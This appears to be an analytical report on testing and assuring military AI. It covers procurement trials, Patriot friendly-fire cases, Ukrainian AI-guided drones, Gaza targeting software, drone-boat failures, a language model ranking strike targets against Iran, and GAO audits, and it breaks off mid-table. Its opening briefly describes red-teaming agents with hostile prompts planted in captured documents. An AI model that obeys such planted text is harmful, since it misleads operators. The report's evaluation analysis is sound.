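The harness must also simulate overloaded or broken networks, because an agent that works well in an office may stall or guess when half of its database queries fail. It must automatically attack the model with hostile prompts, which are inputs designed to make it misbehave. An agent that reads captured documents is especially vulnerable to such prompts because it may treat a sentence in a document as an order.

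The most useful requirement may be to compare people working alone, AI working alone and the two together. Peck, writing for Military Times, quotes the unit's aim of finding out whether teams achieve "better mission outcomes than either humans or AI alone". A model's own score cannot show this, because the result also depends on how the people and the model work together. The comparison is the hardest part to repeat for each new model because it takes real officers' time.

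Companies had until 24 March to respond. As of early October, no award, finished system or test result appears to be public. The request shows that American officials knew what evidence they lacked, and it sets out a sensible way to collect it, but it provides no evidence about any model.

### Britain's AI Model Arena

Britain has made more progress. The Ministry of Defence announced its AI Model Arena on 10 November 2025, with the British company Advai as its partner, according to DSEI Gateway News' *UK to launch AI Model Arena to support suppliers* (2025). Hogan Lovells reports that it went live in March 2026. Suppliers submit models, and the Arena tests them on defence tasks for performance, reliability, robustness and security. The ministry says the Arena can assess up to 100 models at once and that suppliers will get feedback to help them improve.

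The Arena is meant as a first filter. Models that do well go on to fuller testing before deployment. This could help officials who buy AI but lack the technical expertise to judge it. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* finds that British procurement has not had the resources for that expertise.

A competition announced in September shows how the Arena works. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *DDAITF/008 Computer Vision Capability*, suppliers are competing to provide object-recognition software for a swarm of autonomous land drones. The first stage runs from 16 September to 11 October and uses a fixed dataset. In the second, later in October, suppliers work with military users and more representative data. Successful suppliers continue developing their models with the ministry in early 2027. The ministry judges suppliers on their models' performance as well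 as their written proposals, which is clearly better than relying on written claims alone. Because the competition tests computer vision, it will not show how well the Arena can assess language models.

When a ministry picks the best of many models, the winner's score also tends to overstate its ability. Suppose 100 models are equally good and each has an 80 per cent chance of getting any task right. On a test of 500 tasks, luck alone would give the top model a score of about 84 or 85 per cent, and the ministry would expect too much of it. The ministry can correct for this by testing the winner again on fresh tasks, which the later stages could provide. Fresh tasks would also help because suppliers who learn from feedback where their models failed can correct those failures without improving much elsewhere.

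### Approving a model for one use

In The Cipher Brief's *Breaking Down our "Red October" Moment for AI*, a former chief AI officer of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses imagery for the US government, argues that the government should accredit (certify) models for specific uses instead of declaring them safe for government in general. Testers would score a model statistically under the conditions of a particular mission. A general model might still organise the work, but specialised agents or ordinary programs, each tested for its own function, would do it.

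This gives a language model something like the drone's operating conditions. Testers can investigate a claim such as "Suitable for summarising patrol reports in English, up to 20 pages long". A claim this specific also stops people from using a good result on one task to argue that the model is suitable for another.

The boundary is hard to maintain once people start using the model. Hogan Lovells describes a fictional tool, Raven Assist, that a British defence organisation buys to sort sensor data for analysts. Users gradually rely on it closer to live missions, and a contractor feeds its output into another system. Eventually that output influences where a drone is sent, although nobody chose to use Raven Assist for targeting. An accreditation for sorting data would have stopped covering the tool's use at some point without anyone noticing. Hogan Lovells recommends technical controls such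 as access permissions, logs and approval steps, because written limits alone are unlikely to be enough.

The larger objection is the amount of expert time required. Suppose the headquarters wants its model accredited for 50 uses, and the army wants 95 per cent confidence that the model fails less than once in 100 attempts at each. That takes about 300 trials without a failure for each use, or 15,000 altogether. If an expert needs 20 minutes to judge each answer, the work takes 5,000 hours, which is a month's work for about 31 people. If the model changes every month, those 31 people have to work continuously, and they finish accrediting each version just as it is replaced. Accrediting models from eight suppliers would take about 250 people.

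The army can greatly reduce the work of evaluation. A model that drafts routine letters needs far less evidence than one that plans an attack. Software can mark answers that are simply right or wrong, such as a fuel total. When a new model arrives, experts can compare it with the old one on the same tasks and examine only the answers that differ in substance. Richard and colleagues also suggest borrowing from American medical regulators, who can approve a limited range of changes to a device in advance. This approach would suit a new database connection better than an entirely new model.

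It could also keep the old model for longer. This saves the most testing, but the new model may make fewer mistakes, so waiting can reduce accuracy as well as speed. A strict accreditation rule could leave officers with the worse of two models because only that one was accredited. Kane and Chaudhry make the opposite argument about the 30-day rule. They think rushed testing defeats its own purpose, because operators learn to distrust a model whose weaknesses nobody has identified, and then work around it.

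Kane and Chaudhry support the removal of many old barriers, but they write that the Pentagon did not expand its testing staff and infrastructure when it expanded its list of suppliers. They also note that June's presidential memorandum named no office to carry out its assurance pillar and directed no money to it. A bipartisan Senate bill would require large AI contractors to submit new reports on commercial models already in military use, according to Vincent (2026) in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*. If those reports covered changes to the models, testers would at least know when their evidence was out of date.

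## How AI-enabled systems have performed in the field

In war, a system faces much of what test programmes leave out. The enemy is real, tired soldiers operate the equipment, and the system has to work with whatever radios and spare parts have arrived. If the army sent its armed drone to the front, the drone might encounter more new decoys in a month of fighting than testers could build in a year.

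Calculating a failure rate from that month is harder. The army would need to know how often the drone attacked a wrong object and how many times it flew. Armed forces often don't know how many wrong attacks occurred, and they often keep the number of flights secret. The army would also lack a fair comparison. If units with the drone destroy more carriers than other units, that may be because commanders gave it to their best pilots. Outsiders also have to rely on published figures, most of which come from a ministry that wants public support, a manufacturer that wants orders, or critics of the war.

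### Patriot in Iraq, 2003

The best-documented case involves Patriot, an American air-defence system with no learned component. Its computer classifies radar objects by rules that people wrote. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when the system had been in service for more than a decade, Patriot crews shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen.

The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 22 March. A Patriot battery's screen showed it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, heading straight for the battery. The Patriot crew sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, a radio signal that friendly aircraft should answer automatically, and received no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired.

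The British inquiry found eight contributory factors, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004). One was the classification rules, which were very broad because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. A Tornado beginning its descent fitted the rules. The inquiry thought they should have been much tighter and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have.

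Several other things had to go wrong as well. The Tornado's encrypted IFF had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit did not display. The battery lacked the codes for a second, unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery. The Army had trained the crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and the training paid little attention to false alarms. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

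The American account was much shorter. In *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), officials at US Central Command attribute the misidentification to the failed IFF and say that the crew followed existing procedures. Both accounts can be true, but someone who read only the American one might fix the transponder and leave the classification rules unchanged.

The second aircraft was a US Navy F/A-18, shot down on 2 April. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports that one battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and told a command centre, which made the same mistake. Seconds later a second battery also reported a missile. The matching reports made everyone "increasingly confident", and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles.

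If the same feature of the flight path misled all three, their reports together justified no more confidence than one report alone. The published summary did not explain what had misled them.

A Defense Science Board task force (2005) reviewed Patriot's whole record in the war. Patriot performed excellently against ballistic missiles. Crews engaged all nine that threatened the areas it defended, with eight successes and one probable success. But the coalition flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile.

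Patriot's record is another example of the problem of rare targets, because its error rate was low per sortie but high per engagement. It shot down two friendly aircraft in 41,000 sorties, or about one in 20,000. But of the eleven engagements with missiles or friendly aircraft that the task force describes, two were mistakes, or 18 per cent. To show beforehand, with 95 per cent confidence, that Patriot would shoot down fewer than one friendly flight in 20,000, testers would have needed about 60,000 flights without a loss, more than the coalition flew in the war.

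Many training exercises had shown that IFF performed poorly before the 60,000 flights, according to the task force. The task force remained puzzled that the deficiency had never attracted enough support for a proper fix. *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (Government Executive, 2003) reports that an Army briefing acknowledged a training problem as well. Patriot control officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of their skills in keeping track of other aircraft had declined.

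Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq in 2003 it faced a few missiles in a sky full of friendly aircraft. The software behaved much as its designers intended, but in conditions they had not designed it for. The task force recommended giving operators more control. That would help in a crowded sky, but during a large missile attack, the extra seconds operators took to decide could lead to deaths.

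### Guided drones in Ukraine

Ukraine's small attack drones have a simpler task than Patriot because a person usually picks the target. A pilot steers the standard version using video from its camera. Russian units protect valuable equipment with jammers that cut the radio link within 200 or 300 metres, so the pilot often loses control just before impact.

Terminal guidance lets a drone fly the last stretch to its target by itself. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a demonstration by The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian manufacturer. The pilot found a moving car, locked the drone on to it and let go of the control stick. A small onboard computer kept the car in view and steered the drone into it. The system can take over for the last 500 metres, so the pilot can lock on from outside a jammer's range.

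The most widely quoted hit rates come from CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, which draws on dozens of interviews with manufacturers and Ukrainian officials. It reports that autonomous navigation raises the success rate from around 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent, and calls this a three- to fourfold improvement. Those ranges imply a factor of between 3.5 (from 20 to 70 per cent) and eight (from 10 to 80 per cent).

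The improvement from AI guidance also depends on the pilot's skill. CSIS puts the success rate of highly skilled pilots without AI at 30 to 50 per cent. In 2024 an unnamed Ukrainian official gave Reuters the same range for manually flown drones in general, according to GZERO Media's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia*. The 70 to 80 per cent success rate with AI guidance is 1.4 to 2.7 times as high. AI guidance may therefore help beginners far more than experts, which would fit CSIS's finding that soldiers can learn to use it in a day or less.

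CSIS adds that one or two drones can now do the work of eight or nine, which mostly restates the claim about hit rates. If each drone hits 12 per cent of the time, a unit needs about eight drones per hit on average. At 75 per cent, it needs about 1.3.

None of these rates comes from a controlled comparison, and a hit rate depends on which drones are counted. Suppose a unit launches 100 guided drones, 40 are lost before they reach a target, and 45 of the remaining 60 hit. The unit can truthfully report a hit rate of 75 per cent after lock-on or 45 per cent of launches. Comparing the first figure with a manual rate based on launches would overstate the benefit of guidance, because only the manual rate would include drones lost before they reached a target.

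A hit does not always destroy the target either. The pilots CSIS interviewed expect the drone to strike within a "reasonable radius", which usually means somewhere on the tank but not necessarily where its armour is thin. The early users may also have been unusual, since the 10,000 AI-enhanced drones Ukraine began buying in 2024 equalled only about half a per cent of the nearly two million drones it built that year.

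Ukraine has since tested AI-enabled drones from seven manufacturers, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones with AI*. Each manufacturer had up to three attempts to hit a moving, lightly armoured vehicle. The drone had to fly two kilometres, lock on from at least 500 metres and complete the attack without the pilot touching the controls. Six manufacturers achieved the two hits needed to pass and received recommendations for procurement.

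If a drone hits with probability p on each attempt, it passes with probability

3p² − 2p³.

A drone that hits 75 per cent of the time passes in 84 per cent of such tests, and one that hits half the time passes in 50 per cent. A single pass is therefore weak evidence about one manufacturer's drone, ruling out only hit rates below about 14 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. If all seven products were equally good, the six passes together would rule out a hit rate below about 49 per cent, so the trial gives some support to the high figures from the front. But the ministry did not mention jamming, decoys or civilian vehicles in its description of the scenario.

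The ministry also announced that successful strikes with AI guidance had increased tenfold since the start of the year. Without the number of attempts, this figure doesn't show whether the hit rate rose or fell. If units flew twenty times as many guided drones, for example, the hit rate halved.

RSIS (2026), a research school in Singapore, judged in July that Russian jamming had failed to keep pace with Ukrainian drones. Trench Art, a journalist's newsletter, reports that AI targeting largely solved the jamming problem, and dates its large-scale use to 2025 on short-range drones and 2026 on longer-range ones. Drones trailing a fibre-optic cable also resist jamming, as the retired British general Chris Deverell pointed out in the Oxford Internet Institute's *How Can AI Be Deployed Ethically in the Defence Sector?*, recorded in March 2025. He thought that AI was then far from the dominant factor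 in the drone war. A fair test of AI guidance would compare it with control by cable as well as by radio.

Assessments of target recognition are less favourable. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* found in 2025 that both sides were adding limited machine-learning functions to drones rather than fielding fully AI-driven ones. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia* reported that Ukrainian AI drones could not reliably hit moving targets. The six manufacturers that passed the 2026 trial did hit a moving target, but a pilot was watching for a single vehicle on a range, which is easier than having software search a road. In UNN's *An expert explained how the Russians plan to gain an advantage* (2026), which covered Russia's AI-equipped drones, the analyst Rob Lee said that automatic target recognition still made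 a significant number of errors.

Those errors will matter more if software chooses the target. Ukraine's defence ministry says a human always decides whether to strike. But an expert quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* says AI selects and recognises targets in nearly every published Ukrainian strike on distant Russian supply lines, where the operator cannot respond in time. Both statements can be true if a human decides to send the drone and the software picks the lorry. The article also warns that an error on a 200-kilometre flight could endanger friendly forces or civilians. A hit rate does not measure this danger, because a drone that strikes a bus instead of a lorry may still count as a hit.

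### Target lists in Gaza

In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and its partner Local Call published an account by six Israeli intelligence officers of Lavender, a disputed program that rated residents of Gaza by how likely they were to belong to an armed group and recommended people as targets. The officers said it had marked up to 37,000 people as suspected militants.

The officers said the army measured the error rate by checking a random sample of several hundred names. It found that about 90 per cent of those named belonged to Hamas, and then approved wide use of the lists. The program looked for patterns of behaviour and communication, and the officers said the people it wrongly picked out included police and civil defence workers, militants' relatives, people who shared a militant's name, and people using a militant's old telephone. One officer said he spent about 20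 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

The army rejected this description, saying that it does not use an AI system to identify terrorist operatives or predict who is one. It called the software a database for cross-checking intelligence and said that analysts must examine each target independently.

If the officers' account is right, the statistical evidence was better than in most of the other cases. With a sample of 300, the margin of error on a 10 per cent error rate is only about three percentage points. But across 37,000 names, that rate means about 3,700 people wrongly marked, so on that account the army approved the program despite evidence that it made many mistakes. If the checkers relied on the same intelligence as the software, they could also have confirmed some of its mistakes as correct. The error rate doesn't count bystanders or show whether attacks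 on the people correctly identified were lawful, because membership of Hamas does not by itself settle that.

### Drone boats off California

The best-known failures of the US Navy's drone boats happened during tests. In August 2025 Reuters reported that one boat had stalled off California the previous month and that a second, from a different manufacturer, had hit it and vaulted over its deck. Some weeks earlier, another drone boat had suddenly accelerated while under tow and capsized the support boat, throwing the support boat's captain into the water. Reuters' sources attributed these incidents to a mix of software failures and human error, including faulty communication between the boats' own systems and autonomy software from other companies.

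The Wall Street Journal reported in November that more than a dozen boats running software from the defence company Anduril had failed in a test off California in May, and that sailors had warned that lives were at risk.

These accounts rest largely on unnamed sources, and they list failures without the number of successful runs, so readers cannot calculate a failure rate from them. They also describe tests, which are meant to expose faults. A boat that stops when its software rejects a command may be following a sensible safety rule, though in battle it would be an easy target. Most of the faults that Reuters described arose where one company's product met another's. Testing the boat and the autonomy software separately could easily have missed them, much as a ground check of the Tornado's IFF missed the fault that mattered in flight.

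### The 2026 campaign against Iran

The American campaign against Iran used AI on the largest scale of the five cases. Kane and Chaudhry report that Central Command used Claude, Anthropic's language model, through the Maven Smart System to generate and rank roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, a figure that comes from the press. American forces carried out 13,000 strikes over 38 days, according to Pentagon data.

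The numbers measure speed. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, and 13,000 strikes in 38 days is about 340 a day, though listing a target is not the same as striking it. Judging Claude's contribution would require knowing how many of its suggestions officers rejected, how many they changed, and how many of the objects they struck matched the list's description. If one in 100 strikes had hit the wrong object, there would have been 130 mistakes, but the published totals don't include the number of mistaken strikes.

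The February 2026 strike on an Iranian school shows how hard it is to assign a cause. Former military officials have blamed outdated data, but an old database entry could have misled a language model, an analyst, or both in turn. To tell which, an investigator would need records of what Claude received, what it proposed and what the approving officer saw. Official findings may take more than a year. Britain published its summary on the Tornado 14 months after the loss, and Central Command released its findings on the F/A-18 after 20 months. At that pace, findings on the school strike would appear between April and October 2027.

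Kane and Chaudhry worry that users will defer too much to recommendations that are fluent and give exact coordinates. Experiments on automation bias make that plausible, and the Patriot inquiry found that crews had been taught to trust their system. Strike counts cannot show whether users deferred too much over Iran.

### Combat as a test

Some systems went into use despite earlier evidence of the problems that later caused failures. Training exercises had exposed Patriot's IFF problem, and the Israeli officers' sample, if they described it correctly, had measured Lavender's errors. Skydio, an American company, sent reconnaissance drones to Ukraine in 2022. Its older model used fixed radio frequencies, in line with US military requirements from the early 2010s, when American forces faced little jamming. Skydio told CSIS that its team had warned of the weakness. Russian jammers cut the drones'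 links, and the company redesigned the product over more than 30 visits to Ukraine.

Combat also revealed problems that tests had missed. Patriot's broad classification rules caused a public scandal only once thousands of friendly aircraft were flying past the batteries. Ukrainian engineers repeatedly retrain their recognition software on new footage because Russian camouflage and decoys keep changing, and no tester could have supplied that footage in advance.

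Combat is therefore better at revealing failures whose effects the responsible military can see. When friendly fire brings down an aircraft, the air force notices the loss, and investigators can examine the wreckage and recordings and question the crew who fired. An army that mistakenly attacks a tractor 20 kilometres behind enemy lines may never find out, because the victims may be unable to report it or the army may not believe them.

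The effect on the statistics is easy to calculate. Let w be the share of strikes that hit a wrong object and d the chance that the army discovers such a mistake. If the army records no mistakes in n strikes, it can claim with 95 per cent confidence only that

w < 3 / (n × d), approximately.

If an army records no mistakes in 3,000 strikes and every mistake comes to light, the upper 95 per cent confidence limit on its mistake rate is 0.1 per cent. The limit rises to 1 per cent if only one mistake in ten comes to light, and to 10 per cent if only one in 100 does. An army that does not know what share of its mistakes come to light cannot calculate the limit.

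For drones with terminal guidance, d may be lowest when jamming cuts the radio link, which is also when the AI matters most. With a working link, the pilot can watch the video until impact. Without one, the guidance takes over and the video stops, so nobody sees the final approach unless another drone is filming. The pilot may have to guess whether the drone hit its target, the ground or a passing car.

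An army could improve the record without slowing the fighting much. It could store the video and sensor data on a second drone that watches the strike, and have people outside the unit review a random sample of strikes instead of only those that provoke complaints. It could also settle the argument about hit rates by randomly assigning guided and unguided drones to missions. If the true rates are 75 and 40 per cent, about 30 missions of each kind would have an 80 per cent chance of showing a clear difference.

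Comparing rates of wrong strikes would take far longer. To have the same chance of telling a drone that attacks a wrong object once in 1,000 missions from one that does so twice, the army would need more than 23,000 missions with each, and it would have to discover every mistake. By then the drones would have attacked some 70 people, families or vehicles in error, and the enemy would probably have changed its decoys.

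## What audits and surveys find about testing in practice

Outsiders can rarely measure how often a military system attacks the wrong object, but auditors can ask its developers what testing they have done. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, can also see classified records that journalists cannot. Between December 2025 and October 2026, it published three reports relevant to how the Pentagon tests AI.

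### Ten projects out of 378

The newest report, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (14 October 2026), concerns "Responsible AI", the Pentagon's approach to making AI safe and trustworthy. The deputy defence secretary set out its six tenets in a 2021 memorandum, covering topics including oversight, verification and the monitoring of systems in use. The Pentagon's 2022 plan for applying them presents them as a way to speed up adoption, because people hesitate less to use a system they have reason to trust.

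The tenets are not binding. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that they come from a memo rather than a department instruction, but that people who build AI at the Pentagon understand that they matter (KJZZ, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*).

GAO questioned ten parts of the department about one AI project each. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog post, lists them as the five main armed services, three defence agencies, Special Operations Command and Cyber Command. The projects included automatic target recognition and AI agents. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) gives the dates of the survey as 12 June to 14 August 2025, and most of the results:

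| What GAO asked about | Result |
|---|---|
| Whether the office had identified operational risks | 6 yes, 4 no |
| Whether the project's requirements matched the tenets | 4 no |
| Whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment | 7 yes, 3 did not know |
| Whether the component had set up an oversight body, or begun to | 9 yes |
| Whether it had taken steps to set up oversight activities | 7 yes |

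The six offices that found risks did not necessarily do worse than the four that found none, because a team usually finds risks by looking for them. Dstl distrusts developers who find nothing wrong with their own system. The four may not have looked, or they may have had harmless office tools or projects at an early stage.

Published accounts differ on how far project requirements fell short of Responsible AI tenets. According to KJZZ, four officials told GAO that their requirements were not "aligned with Responsible AI tenets". EconoTimes reports the stronger claim that no requirements matched the tenets, which would rule out a project that met some tenets but not others. Even if so, a project could have set demanding accuracy requirements and tested against them.

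The answers from the three officials who did not know about monitoring are the most worrying for assurance, because data drift appears only once a system is in service. These answers may have innocent explanations, since some projects were in early stages, as Czyz pointed out, and an official may not know what a colleague has planned. The seven officials who said yes were also describing plans, and GAO had no monitoring to inspect for systems not yet deployed.

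Two respondents named obstacles that would delay even a conscientious team. The Marine Corps said the department's Responsible AI tools were not available on classified systems. The Air Force said companies' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or characteristics. Without that information, the drone's testers could not tell whether their independent photographs differed from those the supplier had used for training.

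### Why ten answers do not give a rate

Three answers in ten do not show that 30 per cent of the Pentagon's AI projects, or about 113 of the 378 that officials counted in February 2026, have no known plan for monitoring.

Ten answers would be too few to support that figure even if GAO had chosen the projects at random. If three of ten randomly chosen projects have some feature, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true share runs from about 7 to 65 per cent, or from 25 to 247 of the Pentagon's projects.

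GAO chose one project from each component rather than sampling at random, so a component with hundreds of projects counted no more than one with a handful. Three uncertain answers out of ten could therefore correspond to very different shares of all projects. Suppose one large component runs 279 of the 378 projects, nine small ones run 11 each, and all projects within a component are alike. If the three uncertain answers came from small components, 33 projects, or 9 per cent, would lack a known plan. If one of the three came from the large component, 301 projects, or 80 per cent, would lack one.

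A random sample would need to be much bigger. GAO would have to sample about 77 of the 378 projects to estimate the share to within ten percentage points, and about 190 to get within five. It would also need a complete list of projects, and officials told GAO that the true total was probably higher than 378.

GAO warned against generalising from its sample of ten. But in the summer of 2025, at least three officials answering for Pentagon AI projects could not say whether anyone would monitor those systems after deployment, so monitoring plans are not always in place and known to the people responsible. The officials answered five months before the acceleration strategy of January 2026. Although GAO updated its project summaries to March 2026, their answers cannot show what the strategy changed.

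### Three people in ten posts

GAO's staffing figures are more reliable because they are counts, not samples. A 2023 memorandum gave the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office ten posts for Responsible AI, one of them for an AI ethicist. By February 2026 the office had filled three. Its officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the rest while the office restructured. The restructuring followed a change in August 2025, when the office stopped reporting directly to the deputy defence secretary and moved under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering.

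Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) reports that the office's own records showed 29 of the 64 tasks in the 2022 plan unfinished in April 2026. A working council meant to help components share solutions did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed other work, including guidance on generative AI. Four components told GAO that during the gap they ran into problems that collaboration could have eased. The Air Force, for instance, was building its own oversight system and had trouble finding out what others had done. The council has resumed meeting but has no charter that sets how often it must meet.

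These numbers are a poorer measure of testing than they appear. The Pentagon leaves most of the practical work to the components, so the seven vacant central posts do not show how much testing goes undone. The 64 tasks also vary in difficulty. One of the first that components completed was to appoint or hire someone to lead the work, which is much easier than monitoring a neural network in the field.

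A shortage of specialists would matter more, but the Pentagon has not finished identifying its AI specialists. GAO had earlier recommended a timeline for defining and identifying the AI workforce. The department planned to label the relevant jobs by September 2026 but said it needed more money to finish, and it had given no further update by September 2025. Bot Mutiny reports that the recommendation was still open in May 2026. Until the department acts on it, it will be hard to count the staff who can test a learned component.

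Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Military Times that responsible AI should be considered the same as AI that works in operations. On that view, the empty posts will make the Pentagon's AI perform worse. Hegseth had argued in January that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the impacts of imperfect alignment", and complained of staffing and committee cycles that last months or years. On his view, a council that stops meeting might do little harm. GAO's count of vacancies cannot show which view is right, because GAO did not measure whether projects with more help from the centre produced better systems. The Pentagon nonetheless agreed to both of GAO's recommendations, to give the council a charter and address the staff shortage. It had done neither by 22 October, though only eight days had passed.

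### Testers who arrive late

In December 2025 GAO had examined the rules for testing weapons of every kind. It compared them with four practices that it had observed in companies that bring complicated products to market quickly:

- testers help to plan the purchase from the start;
- they test repeatedly during development, and combine developmental with operational testing where they can;
- they have access to the developer's digital twins and to digital threads, which are linked electronic records of a product's design and history;
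- users give their views throughout.

The auditors read the Pentagon's and the services' policies, examined documents from eight weapons programmes and visited three test organisations. The rules for urgent purchases and for software reflected some of the testing practices they were checking for. The services' own policies generally added nothing to the Pentagon's, and the programmes' key documents did not reflect the practices.

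For the drone, involving testers early may be more useful than adding flights later. Testers who join before the army signs the contract can make the supplier hand over its training data and a copy of the network, which the supplier could refuse to do or charge for after signing. Soldiers who try a crude early version can point out that they need to tell army lorries from farmers' lorries while the developers can still collect the right photographs. But repeated testing uses up independent test pictures, so the army would need new ones for the final test.

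GAO also disputes programme managers' frequent claim that problems found in tests cause delays. It calls testing the "canary in the coal mine" because tests expose the optimistic assumptions programmes began with about how well a weapon would do. If GAO is right, less testing would only postpone the discovery of faults. But GAO also criticises the traditional method of testing for reacting to problems too late to speed up development. In June 2025, the expected time to deliver a first usable version averaged about 12 years across 79 major programmes, compared with ten years across 82 programmes in 2019. The 12-year average covers large programmes of every kind, so it is a poor guide to how long a cheap drone should take.

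The Pentagon accepted seven of the 13 recommendations in full and five in part. According to MeriTalk's *GAO Flags Gaps in DOD Testing Policies*, the Navy rejected the remaining one, which would have required its test plans to include a formal process for gathering users' views. The Navy replied that its policy already directs programmes to work with fleet operators. It may have a point, because GAO assessed only binding policies and would have given no credit to a programme that consulted sailors every week by following non-binding guidance. GAO could just as easily have credited a programme whose test plan required consultation that never took place.

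### Cuts at the operational-test office

The office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees operational and live-fire testing across the Pentagon, while the services' own test organisations carry out the tests. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to give up any functions that were redundant or not required by law, and to cut its civilian staff, as GAO noted in the December report.

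The law still requires the office to approve operational test plans for major programmes, so the cuts will probably fall mainly on its other work. That could affect AI more than older technology. Radar testers can use methods that have existed for decades, but somebody still has to develop the testing procedures for generative AI that the office postponed in 2024. The office has legal authority to write testing policy, but that authority doesn't oblige it to do so soon.

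Whether the cuts weaken testing depends partly on how much of the lost work was duplication. If the office was repeating checks that the services had already made competently, a smaller staff would save time and lose little. But the services' testers belong to the organisations that want the weapons, so an outside office is better placed to report that a weapon is not ready.

The Pentagon may not find out how staff cuts affected its test office. Air Force Times' *Pentagon failed to assess impact of cuts to civilian workforce, watchdog finds* reports that GAO found no plan to review the effects of civilian staff cuts across the department, although the law forbids such cuts without an appropriate analysis of their impact. The finding covers the whole department and doesn't show that the test office in particular has suffered.

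The share of all known faults that units discovered only after fielding would measure the effect better than the number of faults the office reports each year. Suppose the weapons under test contain 100 serious faults, of which the full staff finds 80 and a smaller staff finds 50. The number of reported faults would fall by almost 38 per cent, which could be mistaken for an improvement in the weapons. If the faults that testers missed all came to light in service, the share discovered after fielding would rise from 20 to 50 per cent. The army would have to wait some years for this figure, and for the armed drone it would leave out the mistakes that nobody ever discovers.

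### Buying AI without saying how to test it

Agencies make, or fail to make, many decisions about testing in their contracts. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (April 2026) reviews 13 AI purchases by four federal departments and agencies, including four by the Department of Defense. GAO analysed 44 contracts and agreements from September 2018 to February 2025. As with the ten projects, it chose the cases for variety and did not claim that they represented other AI purchases.

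None of the four buyers systematically collected lessons from its purchases, such as which contract terms on testing or data rights had worked. Officials said their policies did not require it. One Pentagon office might therefore learn too late that it should have demanded the training data, and another might make the same mistake the following year. All four buyers agreed to change their policies.

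GAO also found that companies sometimes introduced AI to an agency that had set no specific requirements for it. Testers then have no written specification to check the system against. They can still ask users whether it helps, but they have no agreed standard that would show if users like it for the wrong reasons. In other cases, agencies bought AI as a service, with the supplier providing outputs continuously instead of delivering a finished program. Unless the contract controls updates, the supplier may change the model after the tests.

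The Pentagon has rules that should prevent some of this. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (Lugo and Davis, 2026) examines the Software Acquisition Pathway, the Pentagon's main rules for buying custom software. The study follows two hypothetical programmes, one with AI and one with conventional software, through the planning phase. At each point where a programme office would have to write a document or make a decision, it checks whether the rules give explicit help, partial help or none.

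The pathway did well on frequent software releases and general cybersecurity, and Lugo and Davis consider it a workable basis for testing AI. It gave weak or no guidance on controlling training data, tracing a model's history, deciding when to retrain and handling a decline in performance. Other Pentagon documents filled some of these gaps, but they are separate from those that programme offices must produce under the pathway, so each office has to find the guidance and decide for itself how to apply it.

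Suppose two army offices each buy a version of the drone and must write a test strategy. One writes that it will withdraw the network if recall on fresh photographs falls below 70 per cent in any month. The other writes that it will "monitor model performance as appropriate". Both strategies mention monitoring, but only the first office has committed to act on a specific result.

Lugo and Davis studied rules, not actual programmes, so they cannot say how many offices write the second kind of sentence. A competent team may do far more than the rules require. They worked from the documents in force in November 2025, but their list of the main ones omits the December 2024 operational-testing manual, which has fuller instructions on drift and independent test data. Their result is consistent with GAO's survey, in which three officials did not know whether there would be monitoring after deployment.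 If the rules leave that decision to each office, some offices will probably not have made it.

### Assurance work and dependable systems

All these studies measure whether people have done the work of assurance, such as filling posts, writing plans and bringing in testers. None of them tested a network on images. A drone can still attack tarpaulins even if its project had an oversight body, a monitoring plan and a complete file, and a chaotic project may happen to produce a drone that works well. The British system has the same limitation, since the yearly statements of ethical assurance that defence organisations must submit also describe work done.

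An auditor learns more from the absence of such work than from its presence. If nobody monitors the drone in service, it might still be dependable, but the army cannot know whether it is. That is a fair reason to take the three uncertain answers seriously, even though they give no rate.

The Pentagon may have too few projects to learn, by comparing them, how strongly assurance work predicts good performance. If 20 per cent of systems with poor assurance work failed seriously in their first year, compared with 10 per cent of those with thorough work, auditors would need about 200 systems of each kind to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. That total of 400 is more than the 378 the department has counted.

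Auditors could learn more from fewer, direct checks. They could choose 20 projects at random, have outside testers run each system on data its developers have never seen, and compare the results with the performance claimed in the project's file. If all 20 files proved accurate, the auditors could use the formula for clean trials to say with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 14 per cent of the department's files were wrong. They would need the same access to models and data that the Air Force told GAO it could not get from its suppliers.

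## Does missing assurance keep AI out of use?

If missing evidence keeps military AI out of use, armed forces should be using only the systems for which they have good evidence. The table sorts some public cases by evidence and use, judging the evidence by what outsiders can see.

| | In use | Not in use |
|---|---|---|
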